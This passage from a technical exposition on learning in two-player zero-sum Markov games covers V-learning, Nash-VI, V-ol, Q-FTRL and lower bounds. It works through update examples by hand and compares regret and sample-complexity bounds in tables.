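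Discounting helps because distant rewards hardly matter. The players lose at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$ by ignoring everything after step $L$, so for an error of $\varepsilon$ the horizon only has to grow like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of episodes is then roughly $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This growth is *quasi-polynomial*, which means faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. It is still impractical, since with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the horizon is 44 steps and the formula gives about $10^{44}$ episodes, ignoring constants.

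### Why zero-sum games escape

Foster and colleagues note that a list that repeats one Nash equilibrium has zero regret, because neither player could have gained by deviating in any episode. In a general-sum game this doesn't help, since finding the equilibrium is itself the hard problem. In a zero-sum game, the backward calculation from the last step finds one by solving a linear programme for each state and step. The hardness proof shows only that achieving low regret is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, which is easy when the game is zero-sum, so the proof doesn't establish hardness for zero-sum games.

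The players don't need to know the rules in advance, either. The coordinator's algorithm, Nash-VI, produces policy pairs whose total duality gap over $K$ episodes grows only like $\sqrt K$. Each player's regret is at most that total, so both players have low regret, even though neither could efficiently guarantee it against an arbitrary opponent. But Nash-VI needs to see both players' actions, so a player in an unknown game who can't see the opponent's actions has to find its half of the equilibrium some other way.

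## How can each player learn alone with V-learning?

A player who can't see the opponent's actions can't keep a table of values for pairs of actions, but it can keep one value for each state. V-learning, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this and treats the choice of action in each state as a separate adversarial bandit problem. Jin and colleagues later showed that V-learning works with any adversarial bandit algorithm that meets one condition on its regret.

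### What each player stores and updates

For every state $s$ and step $h$, a player keeps a value estimate $V_h(s)$, a count of visits to $s$ at step $h$, and a policy $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$. The estimate starts at $H+1-h$, the most a player could earn from step $h$ on. The count starts at zero, and the policy starts uniform over the actions. Both players run the same algorithm, each on its own rewards. The min-player uses $1-r$ as its reward, which keeps its rewards between 0 and 1 without changing the equilibria.

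In state $s$ at step $h$, a player does the following:

1. It draws an action from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It adds one to the visit count. Call the new count $t$.
3. It moves its estimate towards the new sample: $\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big)$. It then sets $V_h(s)$ to the smaller of $\tilde V_h(s)$ and $H+1-h$.
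4. It gives the bandit algorithm for this state and step the loss $\ell_t=\big(H-r-V_{h+1}(s')\big)/H$, and the bandit algorithm returns a new policy for this state and step.

The learning rate is $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$, as in Nash Q-learning, and the bonus is $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^3A/t}$, where $A$ is the player's own number of actions. The bonuses and bounds omit logarithmic factors. In V-learning, the bandit algorithm chooses the actions and the value estimates only supply its losses, whereas in Q-learning the table of values determines the policy.

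After $t$ visits, the estimate is a weighted average of everything the player has seen in that state:

$$\tilde V_h(s)=\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\big(r_i+V_{h+1}^{(i)}(s_i')+\beta_i\big),\qquad \alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^t(1-\alpha_j).$$

$V_{h+1}^{(i)}$ is the player's estimate at visit $i$. The weights $\alpha_t^i$ are the same as in Nash Q-learning (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after three visits with $H=2$).

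The bandit algorithm has to weight its losses in the same way. Jin and colleagues use a version of the exponential-weights rule that does so. If the player took action $a$, then for every action $b$

$$\hat\ell_t(b)=\frac{\ell_t\,\mathbf 1\{b=a\}}{\pi_h(b\mid s)+\gamma_t},\qquad L_t(b)=(1-\alpha_t)L_{t-1}(b)+\alpha_t\,\hat\ell_t(b),\qquad \pi_h(b\mid s)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta_t}{\alpha_t}L_t(b)\Big),$$

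with $\eta_t=\gamma_t=\sqrt{H\log A/(At)}$. The small number $\gamma_t$ in the denominator makes the loss estimates slightly too low on average. In return, an action that the player takes despite its tiny probability can't produce an enormous estimate, and this lets the regret bound hold with high probability as well as on average.

### Three updates by hand

In the two-step game from the first section, matching first actions lead to state $X$, worth 1/2, and different ones lead to $Y$, worth 1/4. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the max-player already knows these values and is learning only how to play the first step, and we leave out the bonus.

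On the first visit, the max-player takes each action with probability 1/2. Suppose it takes action 1 and the game moves to $Y$. Since $\alpha_1=1$, the sample 0.25 replaces the initial estimate. The loss is $(2-0-0.25)/2=0.875$. With $\eta_1=\gamma_1=0.833$, action 1 has an estimated loss of $0.875/(0.5+0.833)=0.657$, and action 2 has an estimated loss of 0. The new weights are $e^{-0.833\times0.657}=0.579$ and $1$, so the probability of action 1 falls to $0.579/1.579=0.367$.

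On the second visit, the max-player takes action 2 and lands in $X$. With $\alpha_2=3/4$, the value estimate becomes $\tfrac14\cdot0.25+\tfrac34\cdot0.5=0.438$. The loss is 0.75, and dividing it by $0.633+0.589$ gives an estimated loss of 0.614 for action 2. The averaged losses are $\tfrac14\cdot0.657=0.164$ for action 1 and $\tfrac34\cdot0.614=0.460$ for action 2. The third visit works the same way.

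| Visit | Probability of action 1 | Action taken | Next state | Value estimate afterwards | New probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | $Y$ | 0.250 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 2 | $X$ | 0.438 | 0.558 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 1 | $X$ | 0.475 | 0.437 |

Action 2 led to the better state on the second visit, but its probability fell from 0.633 to 0.442. This happened because even a good outcome counts as a positive loss here, while the action the player didn't take gets a loss estimate of zero. A single update is therefore weak evidence of which action is better. Over many visits, the estimates roughly average out to the true losses, and the action with the smaller loss gains probability.

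After three visits, the estimate of 0.475 is above the first state's true value of 3/8, but only by luck. The bonus is meant to ensure that the estimate is too high. With $c=1$, a million episodes and a 1% failure probability, the logarithmic factor is about 20, and the bonus would be large enough to hold the estimate at its cap of 2 for at least the first hundred visits.

### Why the estimates bound what a deviation could earn

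Jin and colleagues require the bandit algorithm to have low *weighted* regret. Its average loss over $t$ visits, weighted by $\alpha_t^i$, may exceed that of the best fixed mix of actions by at most about $\sqrt{HA/t}$. Ordinary exponential weights would give $\sqrt{A/t}$. The extra $H$ appears because the weights fall mostly on the last $t/H$ or so visits, so the bandit algorithm has only about that many useful samples. Losses range from 0 to 1 and values from 0 to $H$, so in units of reward the regret is about $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$, the size of the bonus.

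With high probability, the estimate $V_h(s)$ is therefore at least as large as what any fixed mix of actions would have earned in $s$, in the weighted average over past visits, against what the opponent did on those visits.

This is enough to bound the value of a best response if the opponent's final policy mixes its past policies with the same weights. Suppose that in state $s$ the min-player picks past visit $i$ with probability $\alpha_t^i$, plays the policy it used on that visit, and continues the same way from that episode. A best-responding max-player doesn't know $i$ when it acts in $s$, so it faces the weighted average that the regret bound covers. Later it might infer $i$ from the min-player's actions. The proof assumes the max-player knows $i$ from the next step on, which can only help it. Backward induction from the last step shows that the estimate $V_{h+1}$ from episode $i$ is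 an upper bound on the value the max-player can get with that knowledge.

So each player's estimate is an upper bound on what that player could earn by best-responding to the other's mixture. To bound the duality gap, add the two players' estimates and subtract the total reward available:

$$D_h(s)=V_h^{\max}(s)+V_h^{\min}(s)-(H+1-h).$$

If both estimates were exact, $D_h$ would be zero, because the two players' rewards add up to 1 at every step. Both players update on the same visits with the same weights, so the rewards cancel in the sum, leaving the weighted average of $D_{h+1}$ over past visits plus the two bonuses. The bonuses add up to at most a multiple of $\sqrt{H^3\max(A,B)/t}$.

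Now add up over $K$ episodes. The learning rate limits the growth of errors to a constant factor, as in Nash Q-learning. The bonuses add up by the pigeonhole argument, but with one counter per state where Nash Q-learning has one for every pair of actions in every state. The visits at each step are spread over $S$ counters, and $\sum_s\sqrt{N(s)}\le\sqrt{SK}$. Over $H$ steps the total is of order

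$$H\cdot\sqrt{H^3\max(A,B)}\cdot\sqrt{SK}=\sqrt{H^5S\max(A,B)\,K}.$$

The duality gap of the two mixtures is at most the average of $D_1(s_1)$ over the episodes. It therefore falls to $\varepsilon$ after about

$$\frac{H^5S\max(A,B)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The product $AB$ never appears. The max-player's bonus depends on $A$ and the min-player's on $B$, because the regret of an adversarial bandit algorithm doesn't depend on how many ways the adversary has of choosing the losses. A max-player with ten actions uses the same bonus whether the min-player has two actions or a million, although the min-player's own learning takes longer with a million.

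Bai and colleagues' original bound was $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. The step size $\eta_t$ in their bandit algorithm was smaller than the best choice by a factor of $\sqrt H$, because it was set as though all past losses had equal weight, when the weights favour recent visits. Tian and colleagues pointed out that correcting the step size saves a factor of $H$ in the bound.

The guarantee needs no reachability assumption, because the optimistic estimates make the players explore. Until the players visit a state, both of their estimates for it stay at the cap, so both treat it as the best state they could reach. Each player therefore records a low loss for an action that leads there and becomes more likely to choose it. The players agree on where to explore without communicating, even though their interests are opposed.

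### What the players end up with

The guarantee applies to the mixture policy from the proof. To play it, each player picks an episode uniformly at random from its own record of training and then moves from one past episode to another, much like in the certified policies of Nash Q-learning. Those policies need the opponent's action to look up the right earlier visits, but V-learning needs only the state, so the players never need to see each other's actions, during or after training. In a state with no earlier visits, a player can play anything, because its opponent's estimate was at the cap.

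In the worked example, a player who picks an episode just after the third visit plays action 1 with probability $0.1\cdot0.5+0.3\cdot0.367+0.6\cdot0.558=0.495$. The policy it would use next in training plays action 1 with probability 0.437. The equilibrium probability is 1/2, but after so few visits, 0.495 is close to it only by coincidence. The theorem's guarantee covers only this mixture, not the current policy.

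The two players pick their episodes independently, although their policies in each episode developed together during training. In a zero-sum game, picking independently rather than jointly does not change the duality gap, because the highest value the max-player can reach by deviating depends only on the min-player's mixture, and the lowest value the min-player can reach by deviating depends only on the max-player's.

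Like the certified policies, the mixture isn't Markov, and it takes a lot of memory to store. With 10,000 states, ten actions per player, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound gives $10^{12}$ episodes, ignoring constants. Each episode changes ten of the player's action distributions, so the record contains about $10^{14}$ probabilities, compared with $10^6$ for a single Markov policy in the same game.

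### A variant that yields a Markov policy

Jin and colleagues get a Markov policy by changing one line. In *monotonic V-learning*, the value estimate may fall but never rise:

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow\min\{H+1-h,\;\tilde V_h(s),\;V_h(s)\}.$$

The estimates for a given state can then only get closer to its value, which they never fall below (with high probability). The output is one average per state and step. For the max-player,

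$$\tilde\mu_h(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{t_2}\alpha_{t_2}^i\,\mu_h^{(i)}(a\mid s),$$

where $\mu_h^{(i)}$ is the policy it used on visit $i$, and $t_2$ is the visit at which the *min-player's* estimate for $s$ last fell. The min-player averages its own policies up to the visit at which the max-player's estimate last fell.

Each player uses the other's index because each player's estimate bounds what that player could earn against the other's average. The min-player's lowest estimate for $s$ comes from visit $t_2$ and bounds the min-player's gain against the max-player's average at that visit. In the worked example, the max-player would take action 1 with probability 0.495 if the min-player's estimate last fell at the third visit, and with probability $0.25\cdot0.5+0.75\cdot0.367=0.4$ if it last fell at the second.

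Monotonic estimates allow a single average because they simplify the backward induction. The estimate for $s$ averages next-state estimates from many past episodes. If estimates only fall, each of these is at least as high as the final estimate for the next state, which bounds the value of a best response to the final policy there. The proof therefore does not depend on the opponent's policy in any particular past episode, and the nesting is unnecessary. The number of episodes stays the same.

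When training ends, the players have to exchange these indices, one for each state and step. A player can't compute its average before it knows the index, so it has to keep its old policies until then.

It seems the players could avoid the exchange. The min-player's estimates depend on the states, its rewards and its bonuses, but not on its actions or its policy. The max-player sees the same states and can compute the min-player's reward as 1 minus its own. If it also knows $B$, it can compute the bonuses. It could therefore keep a copy of the min-player's table, see when each estimate last fell, and update its own average during play. This relies on the game being zero-sum and the opponent running V-learning with the same constants, both of which the guarantee already assumes.

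### What the guarantee leaves out

V-learning's theorem guarantees two policies with a small duality gap after training, but it doesn't bound either player's regret during training. The hardness result of Foster and colleagues for general-sum games doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, but the self-play analysis doesn't prove low regret.

The analysis doesn't even show that the players' average reward during training approaches the value of the game. Their estimates bound that value from above and below, but don't bound the reward that the current policies earn together. Tian and colleagues found the same difficulty when the opponent never changes its policy, so that the learner faces an ordinary MDP. There too, the estimates bound the best possible reward but not the reward the learner is earning.

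These gaps matter in the online setting, where a player's rewards count while it learns and the opponent may play in any way, but not to a designer who trains in a simulator and only wants the final policies.

### V-ol: learning against any opponent

Tian and colleagues adapted V-learning to the online setting as V-ol. Its regret is measured against the value of the game, because the combination lock rules out low regret against the best policy in hindsight unless the number of episodes is exponential in $H$. The value is a natural benchmark because a player who knew the rules could guarantee it against any opponent. Low regret means that, in the long run, the learner earns on average nearly the value or more, despite not knowing the rules or the opponent's moves.

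One step of the self-play proof fails here. In self-play, the excess $D$ enters later averages with total weight $1+1/H$. Because $D$ shrinks as the players learn, the extra $1/H$ adds little to the bound. Against an arbitrary opponent, there is no second estimate to subtract, so the extra weight applies to the learner's expected reward itself, which can be as large as $H$ in every episode. This adds a term of order $H$ per episode, or $HK$ in total, which makes the bound useless.

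V-ol fixes this with a parameter $G\ge1$ that makes the learner forget faster:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},\qquad \beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A}{t}},\qquad \eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{GH\log A}{At}}.$$

The extra weight falls from $1/H$ to $1/(GH)$, so the troublesome term falls to $HK/G$. In exchange, the learner relies on fewer visits, which makes its estimates noisier and multiplies the other term by $\sqrt G$. Up to a small constant term, the regret is at most of order

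$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{HK}{G}.$$

The two terms are equal when $G=H^{-1}(K/SA)^{1/3}$, and the regret is then of order $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, as long as $K$ is at least $H^3SA$. (Here $S$ is the largest number of states at any one step.)

The two-step game has at most two states per step and two actions, so $G$ should be 50 for four million episodes. The hundredth visit to a state then gets a weight of about 0.5 in the estimate, compared with 0.03 in ordinary V-learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is 160,000, or 0.04 per episode.

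V-ol's regret doesn't depend on the number of the opponent's actions. V-ol is evaluated on the rewards it collects as it plays, so it doesn't need to build a mixture of past policies at the end and stores only its current tables.

Against a weak opponent, V-ol can earn more than the benchmark. Tian and colleagues bound the difference between the learner's optimistic estimates and the reward it earns. If the opponent keeps playing badly, the estimates stay well above the value of the game, so the reward must be high too. The value of matching pennies is 1/2, but against an opponent who always shows heads, the learner's estimate stays near or above 1, so V-ol ends up earning nearly 1 per round.

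### A benchmark that depends on the opponent

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a definition in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. "Uninformed" means that the game is unknown. Their *empirical Nash value* is the value of a game in which the opponent, in each state, may use only the policies it used there during the $K$ episodes. If the opponent never changes its policy, this value is what a best response would earn, so regret against it equals regret in hindsight. If the opponent has at some point played each action with certainty in every state, it is the ordinary value of the game.

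A single episode can sharply lower the benchmark. In matching pennies, the empirical value is 1 if the opponent always shows heads. If the opponent shows tails with probability 1 in one of a million episodes, the empirical value falls back to 1/2, although always showing heads would still have earned almost 1 per round.

The algorithm builds on a version of V-learning that Mao and co-authors devised in 2022 for self-play. That version divides the visits to each state into epochs, each $1+\eta$ times as long as the last. It restarts the bandit algorithm at the start of every epoch and updates the value estimate only at the end, setting it to the average of that epoch's samples plus a bonus. With $\eta=1/H$, the regret against a fixed opponent is of order $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, where $S$ is the total number of states across all steps. This settled a question left open by Tian and colleagues, as nobody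 had proved $\sqrt K$ regret for any form of V-learning in an ordinary MDP.

Another algorithm restarts this one whenever its rewards fall too far below its estimates, without needing to know in advance how the opponent will behave. If the opponent changes its policy $L-1$ times, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{LK}$, and in the worst case it is still of order $K^{2/3}$.

### Is $K^{2/3}$ the best possible?

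The only known lower bound was of order $\sqrt K$, which already holds for a single agent in an MDP. Appel and Kosoy (2025) achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$ in games against an arbitrary opponent, but they measure regret against the value of a game in which the opponent sees the learner's action before moving. In matching pennies that value is 0, so every strategy has no regret.

In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues explained in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* why V-learning's regret gets stuck at $K^{2/3}$. Suppose the learner visits the same second-step state in each of a million episodes and has only one action there. The opponent causes no loss in the first 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of these losses reaches only 0.01 by the end. V-learning uses that average as feedback at the first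 step, so over the last 10,000 episodes the feedback adds up to a loss of less than 100, while the true loss is 10,000.

Faster forgetting would shorten the lag, but it would also leave the learner with fewer visits to learn from. If the learner effectively remembers its last $W$ visits, it loses reward of order $W$ when the opponent's behaviour changes. It also loses reward of order $K/\sqrt W$ by relearning from so few visits, even if the opponent never changes. These losses are equal at $W=K^{2/3}$, where each is of order $K^{2/3}$. The epoch version of V-learning provably can't beat this rate in the worst case if $\eta$ is fixed in advance, even in a game with two steps and an opponent who changes its policy at most once.

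The limit is specific to that scheme. The same paper gives an algorithm that doesn't observe the opponent's actions and has regret of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, even against the empirical Nash value. The bound's dependence on $K$ and $A$ is the best possible.

The new algorithm starts from a long list of candidate tables, each predicting the future loss from every state, instead of keeping one evolving estimate per state. For each table, the player learns which actions it would prefer if that table were right. The player also keeps one set of weights over the tables and updates it after each episode. A table loses weight if its prediction for a state was lower than the loss that followed plus its own prediction for the next state.

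In each state, the player then mixes the actions that the various tables favour, using weights computed separately for that state. If it used the overall weights in every state, the predictions behind its choices at one step might disagree with those behind its choices at the next, which is how errors arise in V-learning's feedback. The separate weights give more weight to tables with low predictions, which keeps the player from understating its losses, but stay close enough to the overall weights to limit the noise. The player chooses them to withstand anything the opponent might do in the coming episode.

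The drawback is that the list grows exponentially with the number of states. For the two-step game over a million episodes, where only $X$ and $Y$ need predictions, it already has about $10^{12}$ tables. For the same game, V-ol stores a handful of numbers and performs a few operations per step. Nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can reach $\sqrt K$ regret when the opponent's actions are hidden.

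## How many games does each approach need, and what is the minimum?

Nash-VI, a centralised algorithm, finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. V-learning, a decentralised algorithm in which each player learns independently, takes about $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$. To judge how good these figures are, we need to compare them with the minimum number of episodes any algorithm needs.

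### The minimum

If all of the min-player's actions have the same effect, the max-player faces an ordinary MDP, and the duality gap of a pair $(\mu,\nu)$ is the amount by which $\mu$ falls short of the best policy in that MDP. Solving an MDP takes at least on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, so solving a Markov game does too. Liu and colleagues, who devised Nash-VI, credit the MDP bound to earlier work on single agents, including *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020).

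A rough calculation explains the powers of $H$. Suppose a player may wait at the start for up to a quarter of the episode, then walks through a few branching corridors to one of about $S$ rooms and takes one of $A$ actions there. Every choice wins with probability $\tfrac12$, except one unknown combination of departure time, room and action, which wins with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. A win gives a reward of 1 at every step in the second half of the episode.

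A player who misses the combination loses $\delta H/2$ on average, so if $\delta$ is slightly more than $2\varepsilon/H$, only a player who finds it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Each episode tests one of roughly $HSA$ combinations, and it takes about $1/\delta^2$ tosses to tell such a biased coin from a fair one. The total is about $HSA/\delta^2$, or $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ up to a constant. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of departure times and the other two from the size of the reward.

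Now make the max-player's actions irrelevant instead. The same argument gives $H^3SB/\varepsilon^2$. A method that works for every game needs at least the larger of the two figures, and the larger of $A$ and $B$ is at least half their sum, so the minimum is at least of order

$$\frac{H^3S(A+B)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Bai and Jin stated the two-player form of the bound. The summary table in their paper has $H^2$ in place of $H^3$, but their regret bound, $\sqrt{H^2S(A+B)T}$ over $T=HK$ steps, corresponds to $H^3$, and later papers use $H^3$.

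The bound applies to both coordinators and independent learners, since seeing actions that have no effect doesn't help. It comes only from games in which one player's actions have no effect, so it doesn't settle whether learning is harder when both players' actions matter. Existing algorithms limit how much harder it can be. V-learning shows that the minimum doesn't grow with $AB$, and Nash-VI shows that it grows no faster than $H^3$.

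### What the known methods need

The table below lists methods that have to explore the game by playing it. The number of episodes is the third column divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

| Method | Must observe | Episodes, times $\varepsilon^2$ | Computation | Output for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Both players' actions | $H^4S^2AB$ | General-sum Nash equilibria, with no fast method known | One Markov policy |
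| VI-Explore | Both players' actions | $H^5S^2AB$ | Polynomial | One Markov policy |
| OMNI-VI | Both players' actions | $H^4S^3A^3B^3$ | Polynomial | One Markov policy |
| Nash-UCRL | Both players' actions | $H^3S^4A^2B^2$ | Polynomial | One Markov policy |
| Nash Q-learning | Both players' actions | $H^5SAB$ | One linear programme per step of play | Mixture of past policies |
| Nash-VI | Both players' actions | $H^3SAB$ | $S$ linear programmes per step of play | One Markov policy |
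| Feng and co-authors' Q-learning | Both players' actions | $H^3SAB$ | Polynomial, with few equilibrium computations | Mixture of past policies |
| ME-Nash-QL | Both players' actions | $H^3SAB$ | One linear programme per step of play | One Markov policy |
| V-learning, first analysis | Own actions and rewards | $H^6S(A+B)$ | A few operations per own action | Mixture of past policies |
| V-learning, later analysis | Own actions and rewards | $H^5S\max(A,B)$ | A few operations per own action | Mixture of past policies |
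| Monotonic V-learning | The same, plus one exchange after training | $H^5S\max(A,B)$ | A few operations per own action | One Markov policy |
| Any method | Anything | At least $H^3S(A+B)$ | Any | Any |

OMNI-VI, a 2020 method by Qiaomin Xie and co-authors, introduced the coarse correlated equilibrium to this problem. Its figure has high powers of $S$, $A$ and $B$ because the method also covers games with very many states and a linear structure, while the table applies it to games without that structure. The figures for Nash-UCRL and for Feng and co-authors' algorithm come from the comparison in Li and colleagues' ME-Nash-QL paper, which counts steps of play rather than games and so has one more factor of $H$.

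That comparison also gives VI-Explore $H^8S^2AB/\varepsilon^3$ steps, while Bai and Jin's figure works out at $H^6S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$. The figures differ because Li and colleagues average the duality gap over every policy played, including those that VI-Explore uses only to explore. A designer who wants a good final policy can use the smaller figure.

The methods PReFI and PReBO also avoid the factor $AB$. PReBO needs $H^5S^2(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, about $S$ times as many as V-learning, but it outputs Markov policies. The number of episodes PReFI needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

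All these figures are for the policies that a method outputs after training. Making the players' current policies converge can take more games, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ in matrix games with hidden actions.

### Nash-VI against V-learning

Dividing one leading term by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{Nash-VI}}{\text{V-learning}}=\frac{H^3SAB}{H^5S\max(A,B)}=\frac{\min(A,B)}{H^2}.$$

With $H=10$, the two tie at 100 actions each. For a game with 10,000 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the numbers of episodes are:

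| Actions per player | Nash-VI | V-learning | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{11}$ | $10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| 100 | $10^{13}$ | $10^{13}$ | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{14}$ | $2\times10^{12}$ |

Only the smaller action set affects the ratio. If one player has a million actions and the other has two, Nash-VI needs fewer episodes even when $H=2$. Before Jin and colleagues improved the analysis of V-learning, its bound had $H^6$, so the two algorithms tied at a much larger number of actions, about 1,000 per player when $H=10$.

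In games such as Go, where players take turns and each state has at most $\max(A,B)$ pairs of actions, summing Nash-VI's bonuses gives $H^3S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ games. This is $H^2$ times smaller than V-learning's figure, regardless of the number of actions.

The ratio ignores constants, logarithms and burn-in, and burn-in alone can reverse the comparison. Nash-VI's full bound, without constants and logarithms, is

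$$\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2}\,(1+S\varepsilon).$$

In the example, $S\varepsilon=1{,}000$, so Nash-VI's figures in the table should be about a thousand times larger, and V-learning needs fewer episodes at all three sizes. The leading terms give the right comparison only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/S$, which is 0.0001 here. ME-Nash-QL's factor is $1+H^3\varepsilon$ instead of $1+S\varepsilon$, or 101 in the example. V-learning still needs fewer episodes at all three sizes, by a factor of about ten at ten actions each and by more at the other two. These figures are upper bounds from proofs, and real runs may need far fewer episodes.

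So decentralised learning doesn't always have the worse bound, even though V-learning uses less information. A designer who controls both players can choose whichever method has the better bound, because they can also run V-learning on both sides. Independent learners can't use the centralised method, which has the better bound when $H$ is large and the action sets are small.

### Learning from a simulator

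A learner with a generative model does not need to explore. Papers on this setting count samples instead of episodes. One episode yields $H$ samples, so the lower bound becomes $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

The simplest method is the *plug-in approach*, which Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) analysed for discounted games in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. The learner uses a simulator to draw $N$ next states for every state and pair of actions, treats the observed frequencies as the rules, and solves the resulting game. In the version with $H$ steps, presented in a 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues, $N$ has to be about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. There are $SABH$ combinations of state, action pair and step, so the total is about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Each game gives $H$ samples, so this is equivalent to about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ games, which matches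 the leading term for Nash-VI, a method that has no simulator. A coordinator that estimates the rules therefore needs little extra data to explore once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

Even with good estimates of the values, computing policies by solving one more matrix game per state can multiply the error by about $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a discounted game. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples, or 100 times as many for $\gamma=0.9$. Zhang and colleagues avoid the increase with a solver whose policies change gradually as the estimated values change. One way to build such a solver is to add a small reward for randomising.

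### Why the plug-in approach pays for every pair

The plug-in approach draws its samples without looking at the rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method that learns the rewards only after sampling needs at least on the order of $SAB/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. If the rewards are available from the start, their lower bound has $A+B$ in place of $AB$.

A single state is enough to see the difference. Each pair of actions leads to a good next state with an unknown probability, and that state is worth 1/2, while the alternative is worth 0. After the learner has finished sampling, someone picks a row $a^\star$ and a column $b^\star$ and sets the immediate rewards. Where the row and column cross, the reward is 1/2. The rest of the row pays 1 and the rest of the column pays 0. For three actions each, with the second row and second column chosen, the rewards are

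$$\begin{pmatrix}\cdot&0&\cdot\\1&\tfrac12&1\\\cdot&0&\cdot\end{pmatrix}.$$

Row $a^\star$ is the max-player's best response to column $b^\star$, since every other row gives at most 1/2 in that column, including the value of the next state. Column $b^\star$ is the min-player's best response to row $a^\star$, since every other column gives at least 1 in that row. The value of the game is therefore 1/2 plus the expected value of the next state at $(a^\star, b^\star)$. To estimate it to within $\varepsilon$, the learner must sample that pair about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Because it can't tell in advance which pair will matter, it must sample all $AB$ pairs that often. If it knew the rewards beforehand, it could sample only that pair.

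In return, the number of samples grows only with $\log M$ when the learner must solve the game for $M$ different reward functions. With a single agent, $B=1$ and the two lower bounds are equal, so earlier researchers studying MDPs had no reason to separate the two cases.

### Q-FTRL

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, gave a method that reaches the minimum. Q-FTRL takes its name from Q-learning and from "follow the regularised leader", the family of online learning rules that includes exponential weights. It starts at the last step of the game and works backwards, completing each step before it moves to the one before. At each step it runs $K$ rounds, and in each round each player does the following for every state:

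1. For each of its own actions, it draws one next state from the simulator, with the opponent's action drawn from the opponent's current policy.
2. It adds the reward to its finished value estimate for that next state, and moves its estimate for the action towards the sum.
3. It sets its new policy by exponential weights, so that actions with higher estimates get more probability.

After $K$ rounds, the player's final policy at that step is a weighted average of its $K$ policies. The player also computes a value estimate for each state, with a bonus added, for use at the preceding step. The players can do this without seeing each other's actions, although the simulator must receive both actions in each call.

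Each round uses one sample per state and own action, so the total is $KSH(A+B)$ samples. With $K$ about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, this is $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, the lower bound up to logarithms. If both players have 1,000 actions, a round covers 2,000 actions per state, where the plug-in approach has to cover a million pairs. Q-FTRL manages with so few because it draws the opponent's actions from the policies that the opponent is learning to play, instead of spending samples equally on every pair. (Theorem 7.7 in Chen and colleagues' monograph gives the result for zero-sum games as $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$, with $A$ where the original has $A+B$. The two agree up to a factor of two if $A$ is the larger action set.)

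The guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $H$, with no burn-in, but Li and colleagues' theorem multiplies $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ by the fourth power of a logarithm. For a game with 10,000 states, ten actions per player, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 1% chance of failure, that factor is about 3.5 million. The plug-in bound contains only the first power, about 36. Ignoring constants, the plug-in bound is about 20,000 times smaller than Q-FTRL's in this example, and Q-FTRL's becomes the smaller one only when each player has a few hundred thousand actions. Fourth powers of this kind usually come from the method of proof, so Q-FTRL may need far fewer samples than its theorem requires.

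*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) extends Q-FTRL to simulators that may be slightly wrong. At every step, an adversary may replace a fraction $R$ of the next-state distribution with any other distribution, and each player wants a policy that does well in the worst case. This takes $H^3S(A+B)\min(H,1/R)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is again the minimum up to logarithms. With $H=100$ and $R=0.05$, it takes a fifth as many samples as the exact game. In the worst case, the adversary sends play to the worst state with probability 0.05 at each step, so the players' choices have less influence on distant rewards.

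### The gap without a simulator

Without a simulator, no known method attains the lower bound of $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ games. Even for very small $\varepsilon$, V-learning needs about $H^2$ times as many games as the bound, and Nash-VI about $AB/(A+B)$ times as many. With $H=10$ and 100 actions per player, these factors are about 100 for V-learning and 50 for Nash-VI.

Q-FTRL removes V-learning's two extra factors of $H$. The first arises because V-learning updates all steps of the game at once. Its early samples rely on inaccurate estimates of later steps, so it has to discount them, and only about $1/H$ of its visits are useful. Q-FTRL avoids this by finishing the later steps first. The second factor arises because V-learning's bonus is sized for the largest possible variation in the next state's value, while Q-FTRL's bonus is based on the variation it observes.

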